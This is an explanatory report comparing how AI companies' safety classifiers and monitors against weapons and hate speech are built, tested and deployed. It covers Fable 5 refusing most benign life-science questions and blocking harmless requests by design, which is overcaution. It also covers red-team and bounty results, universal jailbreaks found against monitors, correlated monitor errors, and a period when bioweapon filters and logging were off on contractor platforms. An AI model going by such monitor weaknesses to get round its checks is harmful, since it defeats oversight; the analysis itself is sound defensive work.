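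Disguises of this sort also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions, but fell to 32% under one attack and 49% under another. This did little to reassure the researchers, because the gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find disguises that weaken the model less.

The remedy, the exchange classifier, needed no special training because the existing input classifier worked well when given both sides of the conversation. However, it cost about 50% more to run than the older pair of classifiers.

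To save money, the researchers put a smaller classifier, about a third of the size, in front of the larger one. It checked all traffic and passed on roughly 10%. The smaller classifier can flag content more readily because a false alarm leads only to a closer check. With other engineering improvements, the two-stage version cost 28% as much as the original system. No one in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for it, but expert testers outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

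### Reading the model's activations

The largest saving came from activation probes. A language model normally discards its activations once it has produced a token. A probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

z_t = W·ψ_t + b

Here ψ_t stands for the activations at token t, W for the weights and b for a constant. The result, z, converts to a probability of harm. A z of 0 means 50%, 3 means about 95%, and −3 means about 5%.

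The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. In the researchers' example, a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a small separate model would take about 8 billion, over 20,000 times as many.

Two changes to the training made the probe much better. The researchers averaged its scores over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd word wouldn't cut off a reply. They also gave more weight to errors at tokens where the probe's harm scores were highest. The weight is proportional to e^z, where z is the averaged score, so a token with a score of 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3.

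The weighting is there because a harmful reply and a harmless one can begin with the same words. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared opening, because only one of the two replies becomes harmful. With the weighting, the probe can score the opening as harmless and still learn to raise its score where the text becomes dangerous. Training heavily penalizes a confident false alarm in a harmless reply, which is appropriate because a single flag ends the reply.

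On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe did almost as well as a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. The two tended to make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. Anthropic also says that attackers find it harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its final output.

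In the finished system, the probe checks every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the Haiku classifier. The system then combines their scores:

z_final = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

Suppose the probe gives a student's toxicology question a score of 2, a probability of about 88%, and the classifier gives it −4, about 2%. The combined score is −0.7, or about 33%, so the classifier's score has largely outweighed the probe's. This must happen often, because in a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the second stage cleared more than 99 of every 100 exchanges that the probe sent on.

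*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four systems:

| System | Computing cost (original = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

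A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give.

Anthropic says the finished system uses roughly 1% as much computation as running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version.

The drop in refusals is smaller than the 87% Anthropic describes. That figure compares the finished system's 0.05% with the 0.38 points in the 2025 paper. In the researchers' own comparison, the older design refused 0.073% of messages, which makes the drop about a third. The finished system also refuses slightly more than either of the two intermediate versions. All of these rates are very low, with 0.05% equal to one message in 2,000.

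The evidence suggests that the finished system is harder to jailbreak than the original, but the numbers are small. Testers found one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, compared with about four expected at the original system's rate. The systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions and payments between some rounds. Still, testers found no universal jailbreak in about 1,700 hours of attacks on the finished system, and it refused very little, a combination the 2025 prototype could not achieve.

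### The safety margin

Developers can choose a low refusal rate, but Anthropic chose a higher one for its most capable public model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which Anthropic published as it restored the model after a brief US export restriction, explains the choice with a diagram about cybersecurity. The same reasoning applies to biology.

The diagram arranges requests from benign through ambiguous to harmful. An ambiguous request might be for help finding security flaws in a program, which both defenders and attackers do. A harmful one might be for a chain of working exploits. The classifiers are meant to block both kinds, and they also block a safety margin of requests on the benign side.

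| Row | What it shows |
|---|---|
| A | The usual margin, with some benign requests blocked |
| B | Fable 5's margin, with many more benign requests blocked |
| C | A minor jailbreak, which gets into the margin but no further |
| D | A narrow harmful jailbreak, which unlocks one dangerous behaviour |
| E | A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of them |

The margin also gives the company room for error when someone finds a jailbreak. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic placed the incident in row C. It found that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

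Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. If a company tightens its filters after every breach of the safety margin, they will block more and more harmless requests unless the company also works on reducing false positives, as Anthropic says it will.

The company is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposed scale rates a jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works for, how much effort an attack would still require and how easily other people could find the technique. The first criterion is essentially a test of uplift, so an offensive joke would score zero on it, however many filters it got past.

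### Falling back to a weaker model

A wide margin would be hard to justify if every flagged request were refused, so flagged requests to Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8. The gardener would still get an answer about her dog, but from an older model.

The design is based on uplift, the help a model gives an attacker beyond what is already available. Opus 4.8 is already public, so its answer gives an attacker nothing new, and Fable's classifiers need to guard only the capabilities Fable has beyond Opus 4.8. An ordinary user whose request is flagged by mistake still gets an answer, though a somewhat weaker one. The loss is greater for someone who needs the stronger model, such as a biologist with a difficult research problem.

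OpenAI ran into the restrictions when it compared its own models with Anthropic's. In a test of medical answers, OpenAI used Opus 5 to answer whatever Fable 5.1 refused, according to its *GPT-6 Astra*. It left Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three life-science tests because they refused most of the questions. OpenAI is a competitor, but Anthropic also seems to have thought the safeguards were too broad. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) announced an update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's tests.

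### OpenAI's biology monitors

OpenAI also checks in two stages. Its fast classifiers only identify the topic, and a slower reasoning model then judges the danger, whereas Anthropic's probe screens for harmful exchanges from the start.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI uses two kinds of topic classifier, one of which works from the model's activations. A flag from any classifier triggers a reasoning model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard. The reasoning model blocks the highest-risk replies and some dual-use help, such as troubleshooting an experiment on a respiratory virus or improving a method for growing a toxin. Life-science organisations can apply for looser settings, but these do not allow replies in the most dangerous categories.

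OpenAI measures the monitors by their recall, the share of dangerous examples that they catch. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, gives these figures:

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |
| Prompts | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Replies | 89.7% | 79.8% |

The system missed about one in nineteen of the biology examples. OpenAI deliberately made the test hard, using borderline cases from real traffic, conversations its investigators had found, and synthetic examples, so the figure doesn't estimate how much gets through in daily use. Recall also doesn't count false alarms, so a monitor that blocked every question about biology would score 100%.

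Checking both the prompt and the reply helps, though perhaps less than expected. If the two checks covered the same conversations and failed independently, both would miss about 1.3% of them. The actual figure is 5.2%, which suggests that some conversations are hard to recognise from either the prompt or the reply.

An outside test shows the tradeoff more clearly. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, gave OpenAI's models one set of requests they should refuse and another they should answer. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the harmful requests, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it answered only 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. SecureBio counted evasive answers as refusals, and in its earlier test it had noted that the answers that weren't refusals varied in risk.

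The most worrying result comes from OpenAI's monitoring for cyberattacks, which uses the same two-stage design. The UK government's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours. Its testers had advantages that ordinary attackers lack, including the exact wording of the policy and the monitor's written reasoning. OpenAI worked to fix these jailbreaks before launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones. When four private companies later tested Astra, none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

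## Which parts are shared, and which are already separate?

A request to separate hate-speech filters from weapons filters could mean several things. The two filters might share a model, a rulebook or a team, and a company can split one of these without changing the others.

| Layer | What sharing means | What separating would take |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier weights | One trained model scores both kinds of harm | Training, testing and running a second model |
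| Training method | The same recipe produces both classifiers | Developing another recipe, for little obvious gain |
| Written policy | One document defines both kinds of harm | Two documents, and retraining wherever the rules change |
| Threshold | One cut-off applies to both | A score for each category, and a cut-off for each score |
| Serving pipeline and logs | Both filters use the same route, switches and records | Separate routes, switches and records |
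| Action | A flag has the same consequence in both cases | A rule that gives each category its own consequence |
| Team | The same people write the rules and handle the cases | Separate staff, or at least separate managers |

Thresholds are the easiest layer to separate, because doing so takes little more than choosing another number. Teams are probably the hardest to split. Several companies have already separated some of the other layers.

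### Weights and training

The most literal form of sharing is to use the same weights for both filters. Llama Guard 4 is a single model that covers both hate and weapons, so a new version can change how it handles either. If Meta retrained it to tolerate more rude jokes, the company would also have to check that it still caught requests for nerve gas.

Giving each filter its own weights usually costs more, because a second model has to process every message. Activation probes largely avoid that cost, since a company could train one for hate and another for weapons and run both with little extra computation. Cost is therefore a weak reason for a company to combine the two filters on its own chatbot. A developer who rents somebody else's chatbot usually can't access its activations and would have to pay for the second model.

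Anthropic already runs many classifiers at once. The fine-tuned ones have their own weights, but two prompted ones that Anthropic counts as separate can be the same Claude model, with the same weights and different instructions.

Companies have gone furthest in separating the detection of child sexual abuse material. Anthropic compares a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each uploaded image with databases of known material. From January to June 2026, it sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US organisation that collects them. Hash matching produced 12,614 of these, and a classifier for material that isn't in the databases produced 2,018. OpenAI tells developers not to send even suspected abuse images to its moderation endpoint, and offers approved organisations a dedicated image classifier instead. The general endpoint still has a category for text that sexualises children. So a company can take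 part of a subject out of its shared tool when it has a strong enough reason, here presumably the law on handling such images.

Sharing a training method matters much less. Anthropic's method of generating examples from written rules works for many subjects, and what the resulting classifier blocks depends on the rules. A shared method can lead to shared weaknesses, for example if the model that writes the examples is poor at some language. But a new method for hate speech would not make a strict hate-speech rule more lenient.

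### Policy and thresholds

Anthropic's rules are shared at the highest level. A single Usage Policy covers subjects as different as election integrity and cybersecurity. The staff who maintain it consider possible harms along five dimensions (physical, psychological, economic, societal and individual autonomy), which can apply to both nerve agents and racist leaflets.

The rules that shape the weapons classifiers are already separate from those on hate speech. Fable's biology classifier has its own constitution, which Anthropic rewrote in the summer of 2026 to permit more harmless uses, without having to revise any rule on hate speech. Anthropic says it asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, generated new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. Its staff then checked that the classifier still triggered on harmful and dual-use research.

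Some companies also have a separate public document for catastrophic risks. The *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) from xAI, which makes the Grok models, concentrates on four: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control over AI, and harmful manipulation. The company's Acceptable Use Policy covers everything else. This doesn't fully separate speech from weapons, because large-scale manipulation is done mostly with words. A mass propaganda campaign, for example, could fall under the framework.

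The best threshold for a classifier depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose a score p is the true probability that a request is dangerous. Let M be the cost of missing a dangerous request and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. Letting the request through has an expected cost of pM, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)B. Blocking is the better choice when

p > B / (B + M)

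If missing harmful content is as bad as blocking harmless content, the threshold is 0.5. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 0.01. A toxicology student whose question scores 0.1 would get an answer under the first threshold but not the second. Since a missed insult does far less damage than a missed recipe for a pathogen, a single threshold for both would almost certainly be wrong for one of them.

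Companies also disagree about thresholds for the same subject. Anthropic deliberately blocks many harmless biology questions on Fable. xAI, which now does business as SpaceXAI, considers the risk from refusing routine biology questions as serious as the risk from helping someone misuse biology. The company is comparing total risks, so its view doesn't imply a threshold of 0.5. Routine questions vastly outnumber dangerous ones, so the totals could be equal even if answering one dangerous question were thousands of times worse than refusing one routine question.

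Grok still refuses many sensitive biology questions. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) reports that the model refused 90.7% of the most sensitive questions in an internal test, up from 83.3% for Grok 4.5. The company describes these questions as non-malicious but potentially useful for building a biological weapon. It seems to have run the test without the production safeguards. If so, the refusals came from the model's own training, and a filter could only add to them.

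Outside developers' control varies by product. With OpenAI's endpoint, a developer can be strict about threats and relaxed about swearing. Google lets developers adjust some filters but not others. With Llama Guard, a developer who wants separate thresholds for hate and weapons has to run the model twice.

### The pipeline and its logs

A classifier can score a message only if other software sends the message to it. A company may offer the same chatbot through a consumer app, a service for developers and internal tools, and the classifier protects only those that send it their messages.

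Even one route can have gaps. OpenAI now lets developers request moderation scores in the same call that generates an answer. The scores cover what the model sends to outside tools and what the tools return, but not the tools' names and descriptions. If the check fails, the service can return an error in place of the scores, and a developer's program that doesn't check for the error could show users an unmoderated answer.

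In its *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, Anthropic disclosed a much larger gap. It first released models with classifiers against biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and give feedback on its answers. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports roughly 50,000 people with access and about 133 million exchanges.

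Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the model. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many vendors' checks could not have stopped even what Anthropic calls CB-1 attackers, apparently the less capable tier in its plans for guarding against chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

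The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so the system kept no list of suspicious exchanges to review. A more accurate classifier or a stricter threshold would have made no difference.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had typed during those months. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, 757 of them from Anthropic's own teams. According to Constantin, all but 62 of the other 440 came from deliberate red-teaming. These numbers are small compared with 133 million exchanges, but the search could find only what Sonnet 5 recognised as dangerous.

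Separating logging from blocking would have been more useful than separating the hate and weapons pipelines, because the classifiers could then have left a record even with blocking turned off. Separate pipelines might not have prevented the mistake, and they would have given engineers more switches to set wrongly.

Counting the blocked messages on each route might also have revealed the problem. Anthropic's later classifiers refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic to Sonnet 4.5. At that rate, 133 million exchanges would have produced about 66,500 refusals, most of them probably false positives. Contractors' conversations aren't ordinary traffic, but a count of zero should still have looked odd.

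The risk report also describes a smaller incident, in which a few contractors obtained a key that gave them unrestricted access to Mythos Preview, a more powerful model. In that case there were logs, and Anthropic concluded from them that the risk was low. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) thinks the company is right to worry most about similar gaps that nobody has found. If someone claimed to have got past the classifiers, thezvi would think there was a good chance that they had found access that the classifiers didn't cover, rather than a jailbreak.

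### What happens to a flagged request

Anthropic gives different categories different consequences. As of December 2026, its help page for the Fable models lists these:

| Request | What happens on Fable |
|---|---|
| Offensive hacking techniques, such as building malware | Opus 4.8 answers instead |
| Dual-use biology, including much of virology and toxicology | Opus 5 answers instead |
| Some work on developing frontier language models, such as designing specialised chips | Opus 5 answers instead |
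| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Fable blocks the request, and no other model answers |

The list doesn't include hate speech. Its last two rows concern the development and copying of AI models rather than weapons. The list may also be incomplete, because Anthropic gives reasoning extraction as one example of a request that it blocks outright.

Falling back to an older model would not help against hate speech, because an older model can write a racist leaflet about as well as Fable can. Anthropic says it matches its safeguards to each model's capabilities, and the ability to insult people is not new with Fable.

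Anthropic handles other violations in several ways. One of its reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, lists three protections against harmful and illegal content: the constitution used to train Claude, feedback from people, and classifiers that check prompts. This constitution is a set of principles for Claude's own behaviour and is separate from the constitutions for classifiers.

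After a violation, Anthropic can also steer the answer with added instructions, warn the user or close the account. It stops an answer entirely only in what it calls "a narrow set of cases".

Suppose a user asks Fable for a leaflet that calls an ethnic group vermin. Claude would probably decline in its own reply. That refusal is a safeguard, but it doesn't come from the classifiers on the Fable list, so the user would see no notice that the model had switched. If the user kept asking, the company might send a warning. The gardener with the castor-oil plant might instead trigger one of the listed classifiers. She would then see a notice that Opus 5 had answered her question, and Opus would handle the rest of the conversation unless she switched back.

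Billing also varies by category. When a classifier stops a request before Fable has written anything, Anthropic still charges for it if the category is biology, frontier-model development or distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. It doesn't charge if the category is hacking. The company says the charges discourage coordinated attacks on the safeguards and apply where its false-positive rates are lowest.

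That last claim may puzzle biologists, given how many ordinary questions Fable blocks. Anthropic presumably counts a block as a false positive only if the request falls outside the category as the company defined it. Blocking a harmless virology question would then count as correct if the company had deliberately included such questions in the category.

Anthropic has therefore largely separated the action layer already. Another company could do the same with a short list of rules for what follows a flag in each category, provided its classifiers report the category.

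### The team

Anthropic's Safeguards team is the most fully shared layer. It writes the Usage Policy, helps train Claude, tests new models, runs the classifiers and investigates misuse. Its members include engineers, policy specialists and people who study how attackers operate.

Within the team, the work on weapons looks quite different from the work on speech. Before a release, Anthropic tests whether Claude follows the policy on subjects such as self-harm. For CBRN weapons and high-yield explosives, it works with governments and private companies to measure uplift. It checks for political bias by giving Claude prompts from opposing viewpoints and comparing the answers. Outside partners also differ by subject. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue helped with election information in 2024, and ThroughLine, which supports people in crisis, advises on self-harm.

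The work is shared again when Anthropic investigates misuse. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers seven areas of harm, and the same investigators handle both influence operations and biological misuse. The company also applies the idea of uplift far beyond weapons, trying to estimate how much faster, more widely and more deeply an attacker could operate with AI than without it.

A shared team can notice patterns that separate teams might miss. Suppose an account asks for recruitment leaflets for a violent racist group and, a week later, for help growing a bacterium. Somebody who can see both requests has a reason to look more closely. Two teams with separate logs might each see one ambiguous request and move on. Anthropic already summarises individual interactions, then analyses each account's summaries to find misuse that shows up only in aggregate. It describes this method for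 hacking and for models that operate a computer, but the same reasoning applies to weapons.

A company could keep that advantage by giving the two jobs separate managers and letting both see the most serious cases. It would need rules about what information the managers share. They would still dispute some cases, such as propaganda that celebrates a chemical attack and explains how to repeat it.

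### xAI's narrower filters

Of the companies compared here, xAI comes closest to limiting its filters to severe harms. Its *RMF Draft* (2025), an early version of its risk framework, proposed classifiers for questions about weapons of mass destruction and cyberterrorism. By November, the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) described filters that reject requests involving biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. xAI trained the filters on synthetic and real data, and used Grok to apply different attacks.

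The Grok 4.6 card from August 2026 lists the same subjects, along with separate safeguards for cybersecurity. None of these documents names hate speech among the filters' subjects, but xAI introduces its lists with "such as" or "including", so they may not be complete. Self-harm is a traditional concern of content moderation, so even this short list mixes the two purposes.

xAI relies on other methods for the rest of its rules. It trains Grok to refuse requests that show a clear intent to cause severe harm or commit crimes. It also gives the model written instructions that encourage honesty and discourage needless refusals. For radiological and nuclear weapons, the Grok 4.6 card mentions the refusal policy and these instructions but no dedicated filter. The framework from June is broader, with classifiers for CBRN topics in general.

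It's hard to tell how much the filters contribute. The April card, xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), reports that the input filter refused almost all direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge, but direct requests are the easiest to catch. Grok 4.6 refused every dangerous request in xAI's own biology and chemistry tests, and it got 97.9% right on a test of radiological and nuclear questions run by Scale AI. The lack of a nuclear filter might explain the lower score, but so might the difference between the tests. The scores reflect the model's training as well as any filters.

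SpaceXAI runs the filters only "on some deployment surfaces", meaning some of the apps and services through which people reach Grok 4.6. At its release, these included a developer service, a coding tool and add-ins for Microsoft Office. After the contractor gap at Anthropic, it is natural to ask which routes to the model any weapons filter leaves out.

The details may already be out of date, because SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) announced "an entirely new safeguard stack" in September. The announcement gives test results but doesn't list the subjects the filters cover. The company reported that Grok 4.7 let through 3.3% of risky dual-use requests in its internal hacking test and rarely blocked legitimate security work.

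### How the providers compare

The companies' documents show a fairly consistent division:

| System | Does one classifier cover hate and weapons? | Who sets the threshold? | What follows a flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Guard 4 | Yes, as two of fourteen categories | The developer | Whatever the developer chooses |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Yes, but no category is specific to CBRN weapons | The developer, for each category | Whatever the developer chooses |
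| OpenAI's biology monitors | No, they cover biological and chemical risks | OpenAI | A closer check, then possibly a block |
| Anthropic's Fable classifiers | No, and hate is not on the published list | Anthropic | A weaker model answers, or a block |
| xAI's filters for Grok 4.6 | Hate is not among the subjects named | xAI | A refusal |

The general tools for outside developers cover both hate speech and weapons misuse, while the filters that companies have built for dangerous capabilities in their own chatbots mostly leave out hate speech. The reasons are probably as much commercial as principled. A small developer wants one inexpensive service that catches anything likely to harm its users or its reputation. A company that releases a frontier model needs a specialised filter for abilities that earlier models lacked.

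Splitting the classifiers would therefore change little at Anthropic, where the main things still shared are the Usage Policy and the team. It would change more for the general tools, though developers who use Llama Guard can already make the split by editing the prompt.

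## Can one classifier do both jobs well?

One classifier can usually recognise both a crude slur and a blunt request for nerve gas. It does worse when a dangerous request reads like ordinary science. This weakness seems to come less from using one model for both jobs than from the data developers train it on and the categories they train it to distinguish.

| | Hate speech | Help with CBRN weapons |
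|---|---|---|
| How common it is | Fairly common | Extremely rare |
| Cost of a miss | Somebody reads something hateful | At worst, many deaths |
| Definition | People disagree about where it begins | Most people agree about weapon recipes, fewer about dual-use research |
| Who can label it | Most people who know the language and its slang | Often only a specialist |
| Attempts at evasion | Mostly casual | Sometimes patient and skilled |

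The last two rows show why weapons filters need different training. *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications* (2026) gives the example of a request to make a viral vector, a modified virus, better at transduction, or carrying genes into cells. Gene therapy researchers routinely make this request. Whoever labels it has to know which viruses and which changes would be alarming, and even then may not be able to tell from the text whether the request is dangerous. According to *SciHazard* (2026), automated judges such as Llama Guard lack this knowledge and rely on superficial cues in the wording.

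A user who wants a racist joke can write one himself, so he has little reason to spend a week on a jailbreak. Someone who wants a pathogen but lacks the knowledge to make one has more reason to try. Filters that specialise in spotting disguised requests often flag harmless ones too. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 filters, including five built to detect jailbreaks and similar attacks. Those five wrongly flagged a median of 50.4% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, compared with 14.2% for general-purpose language models used as filters.

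Labels are open to dispute well beyond hate speech. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combined 32,460 examples from nine safety datasets and used three commercial language models to relabel them. The models' labels differed on 12,327 examples (38%), either about whether the example was unsafe or about which rules it broke, so people had to decide those.

### A million messages

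Weapons requests are rare, which causes a problem that better labels can't remove. Suppose a company's chatbot receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 10,000 are hateful and 10 seek help with a weapon. The company runs a hate filter and a weapons filter. Each catches 95% of the messages it is meant to catch and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Hate filter | Weapons filter |
|---|---|---|
| Messages it should catch | 10,000 | 10 |
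| Correct flags | 9,500 | 9.5 |
| False flags | 9,900 | About 10,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 49% | 0.1% |

The two filters have the same error rates, but about half of the hate filter's flags are correct, compared with only one in a thousand of the weapons filter's. The gardener with the castor-oil plant could easily be among the 10,000 people the weapons filter wrongly stops.

In general, if a share π of messages is harmful, and a filter catches a share r of those and flags a share f of the others, then the share of its flags that are correct is

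πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

Correct and false flags are equal in number when πr = (1 − π)f, where π is the share of messages that are harmful, r is the share of harmful messages the filter catches, and f is the share of harmless messages it flags. For the weapons filter, π is 0.00001 and r is 0.95, so f has to be about 0.0000095, or one false flag in about 105,000 harmless messages.

Whether 10,000 false flags are too many depends on what happens after a flag. If a slightly weaker model answers instead, most users will lose little. If a person has to spend a minute reading each flagged message, the review takes 167 hours and finds nine or ten real cases. Companies do accept lopsided ratios of false flags to real cases. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a refusal rate of 0.05% for Anthropic's system. At that rate, the system would refuse 500 of the imaginary million messages, and at most ten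 of those refusals could be correct.

Developers also have trouble finding out whether a filter is good enough. Waibl and colleagues tested filters on 300 harmless prompts, and several filters flagged none of them. They calculate that such a filter could still wrongly flag up to 1.3% of ordinary content, which is more than a thousand times too high for the example. By the usual rule of thumb, a developer would need about 300,000 harmless messages without a single false flag to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.001%. Only a company with a lot of real traffic can easily run that test, and someone would still have to check that the traffic was harmless.

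### What a second check adds

Companies that guard against weapons misuse usually send flagged messages to a second, more careful classifier. Suppose the second one also catches 95% of dangerous messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It receives only the 9.5 correct flags and 10,000 false ones from the first stage, and keeps about 9 of the correct flags and 100 of the false ones. One flag in twelve is then correct, instead of one in a thousand. But the second classifier also misses some dangerous messages, so the share caught falls from 95% to about 90%.

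This calculation multiplies the two stages' rates together. *Agentic Security* (2026), on automated searches for security flaws, does the same for a case where 5% of the items are real flaws. A first stage that catches 90% of real flaws and wrongly flags 30% of the other items is right in 14% of its reports. Adding a judge that catches 85% of the real flaws in those reports and wrongly flags 10% of the rest raises the figure to 57%.

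Multiplying the rates is valid only if the two stages' errors are independent. That is unlikely here, because the harmless messages that a first classifier wrongly flags tend to be confusing ones, such as a toxicology student's homework. If the second classifier wrongly flagged 30% of those instead of 1%, 3,000 false flags would remain alongside the 9 correct ones. *Agentic Security* warns that two prompts to the same underlying model amount to a single detector that takes longer to run.

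Using different models helps less than one might hope. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine language models on 1,000 items of text and found that it was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two different kinds of automated judge and also found shared errors, with only small gains from using one after the other. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that safety filters often miss the same harmful requests as the chatbots they protect, and that adding more filters catches few of them.

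A second stage can be worthwhile even if it adds no accuracy. *CT0* (2026) describes a fast classifier that decides the clear cases and sends only the uncertain ones to a slower judge:

| On 2,210 requests designed to mislead | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fast classifier alone | 88.9% | 6.7% |
| Fast classifier, then judge | 94.4% | 14.8% |
| Judge alone | 96.6% | 14.3% |

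The combination did slightly worse than the judge alone, but the judge had to read only about a third of the requests.

### Hate and weapons in the same test

If rarity were the only measure of difficulty, existing guard models should find weapons harder than hate. In Waibl and colleagues' test of user prompts, they found weapons easier. The test had 100 harmful prompts in each of eleven categories, and these are the shares that some of the filters caught:

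| Filter | Hate speech | CBRN |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of 24 filters | 73.3% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3Guard (largest, strict mode) | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| WildGuard, an open guard model | 83.0% | 97.0% |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 76.0% | 88.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (smaller version) | 71.2% | 97.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 42.2% | 77.4% |
| analyze-text, a moderation service | 90.0% | 51.0% |

OpenAI's endpoint caught most of the weapons prompts even though it has no category for them. The only filter in the table that did better on hate, analyze-text, caught 93% of sexual content but only 7% of requests for help with hacking, as one would expect from a tool designed to moderate speech. The researchers ran it only once, so its figures are less certain than the others.

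The weapons prompts were probably easy because they were so blunt. The researchers left out borderline cases, and their published example asks outright how to create a deadly biological weapon, which is recognisable as harmful without any knowledge of biology. Many of the hate prompts were statements rather than requests, such as a claim that people in wheelchairs are faking. A general-purpose model asked only whether a prompt is "harmful" might reasonably let some of these through because they contain no request. The scores therefore measure how well filters recognise openly stated intent, and give little indication of how they would handle a laboratory question that mentions no weapon.

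The pattern also changes with the language. In Arabic, Abdelnasser and colleagues measured how many unsafe replies three guard models caught:

| Guard model | Weapons | Hate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 87.3% | 90.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 33.3% | 4.8% |
| PolyGuard | 9.5% | 16.7% |

Two of the three guard models did slightly better on hate than on weapons. The samples are small, with 63 unsafe replies about weapons and 42 hateful ones, but the differences between the models are far too large to be due to chance. For an Arabic-speaking service, the choice of guard model would matter more than whether it used one filter or two.

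The Arabic results also show why developers shouldn't rely on overall accuracy. Llama Guard 4 missed almost all the hateful replies in the hate category but still classified 62.5% of the category's replies correctly, close to the 65% that a program would have scored if it labeled every reply safe.

### Harm that takes expertise to recognise

The best evidence on requests that only a specialist would recognise as harmful comes from finance, medicine and law. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to obscure high haircuts when valuing assets. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk, so the user wants to make risky assets look safer. A filter that detects only the ordinary meaning of "haircut" has no basis for flagging the request.

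The researchers collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write harmful requests based on them. They made harmless requests from Wikipedia articles on the same subjects, so that their classifier wouldn't learn to flag all jargon. Three language models from different companies then sorted the examples into thirteen kinds of harm or marked them harmless. The researchers kept an example only if at least two of the three models assigned it the same category. Ordinary conversations and existing safety data brought the collection to 58,928 prompts, many with replies. The researchers set aside 2,275 examples from the three specialist fields for testing.

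They trained a single classifier, ExpGuard, on all the rest and compared it with existing tools. These are the F1 scores:

| Filter | Specialist prompts | Specialist replies | General prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 93.3 | 92.7 | 85.7 |
| WildGuard | 84.4 | 77.4 | 84.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.1 | 84.2 | 78.9 |
| ShieldGemma | 17.3 | 9.3 | 68.4 |
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | 0.5 | 0.6 | 36.7 |
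| Perspective API | 0.3 | 0.6 | 32.3 |

The last column is an average over six public tests. The scores near zero are not as bad as they look, because nobody designed those two tools to detect financial fraud or bad medical advice. But a banking chatbot that relied on either tool would have almost no protection against this kind of misuse.

When the researchers retrained ExpGuard without the specialist examples, its score on specialist prompts fell from 93.3 to 85.3, about level with WildGuard. Its score on general prompts hardly changed, from 85.7 to 85.1. So one model learned the expert subjects without getting worse at the ordinary ones. The general guard models had apparently lacked the right examples, and fixing that didn't require a separate model for each field.

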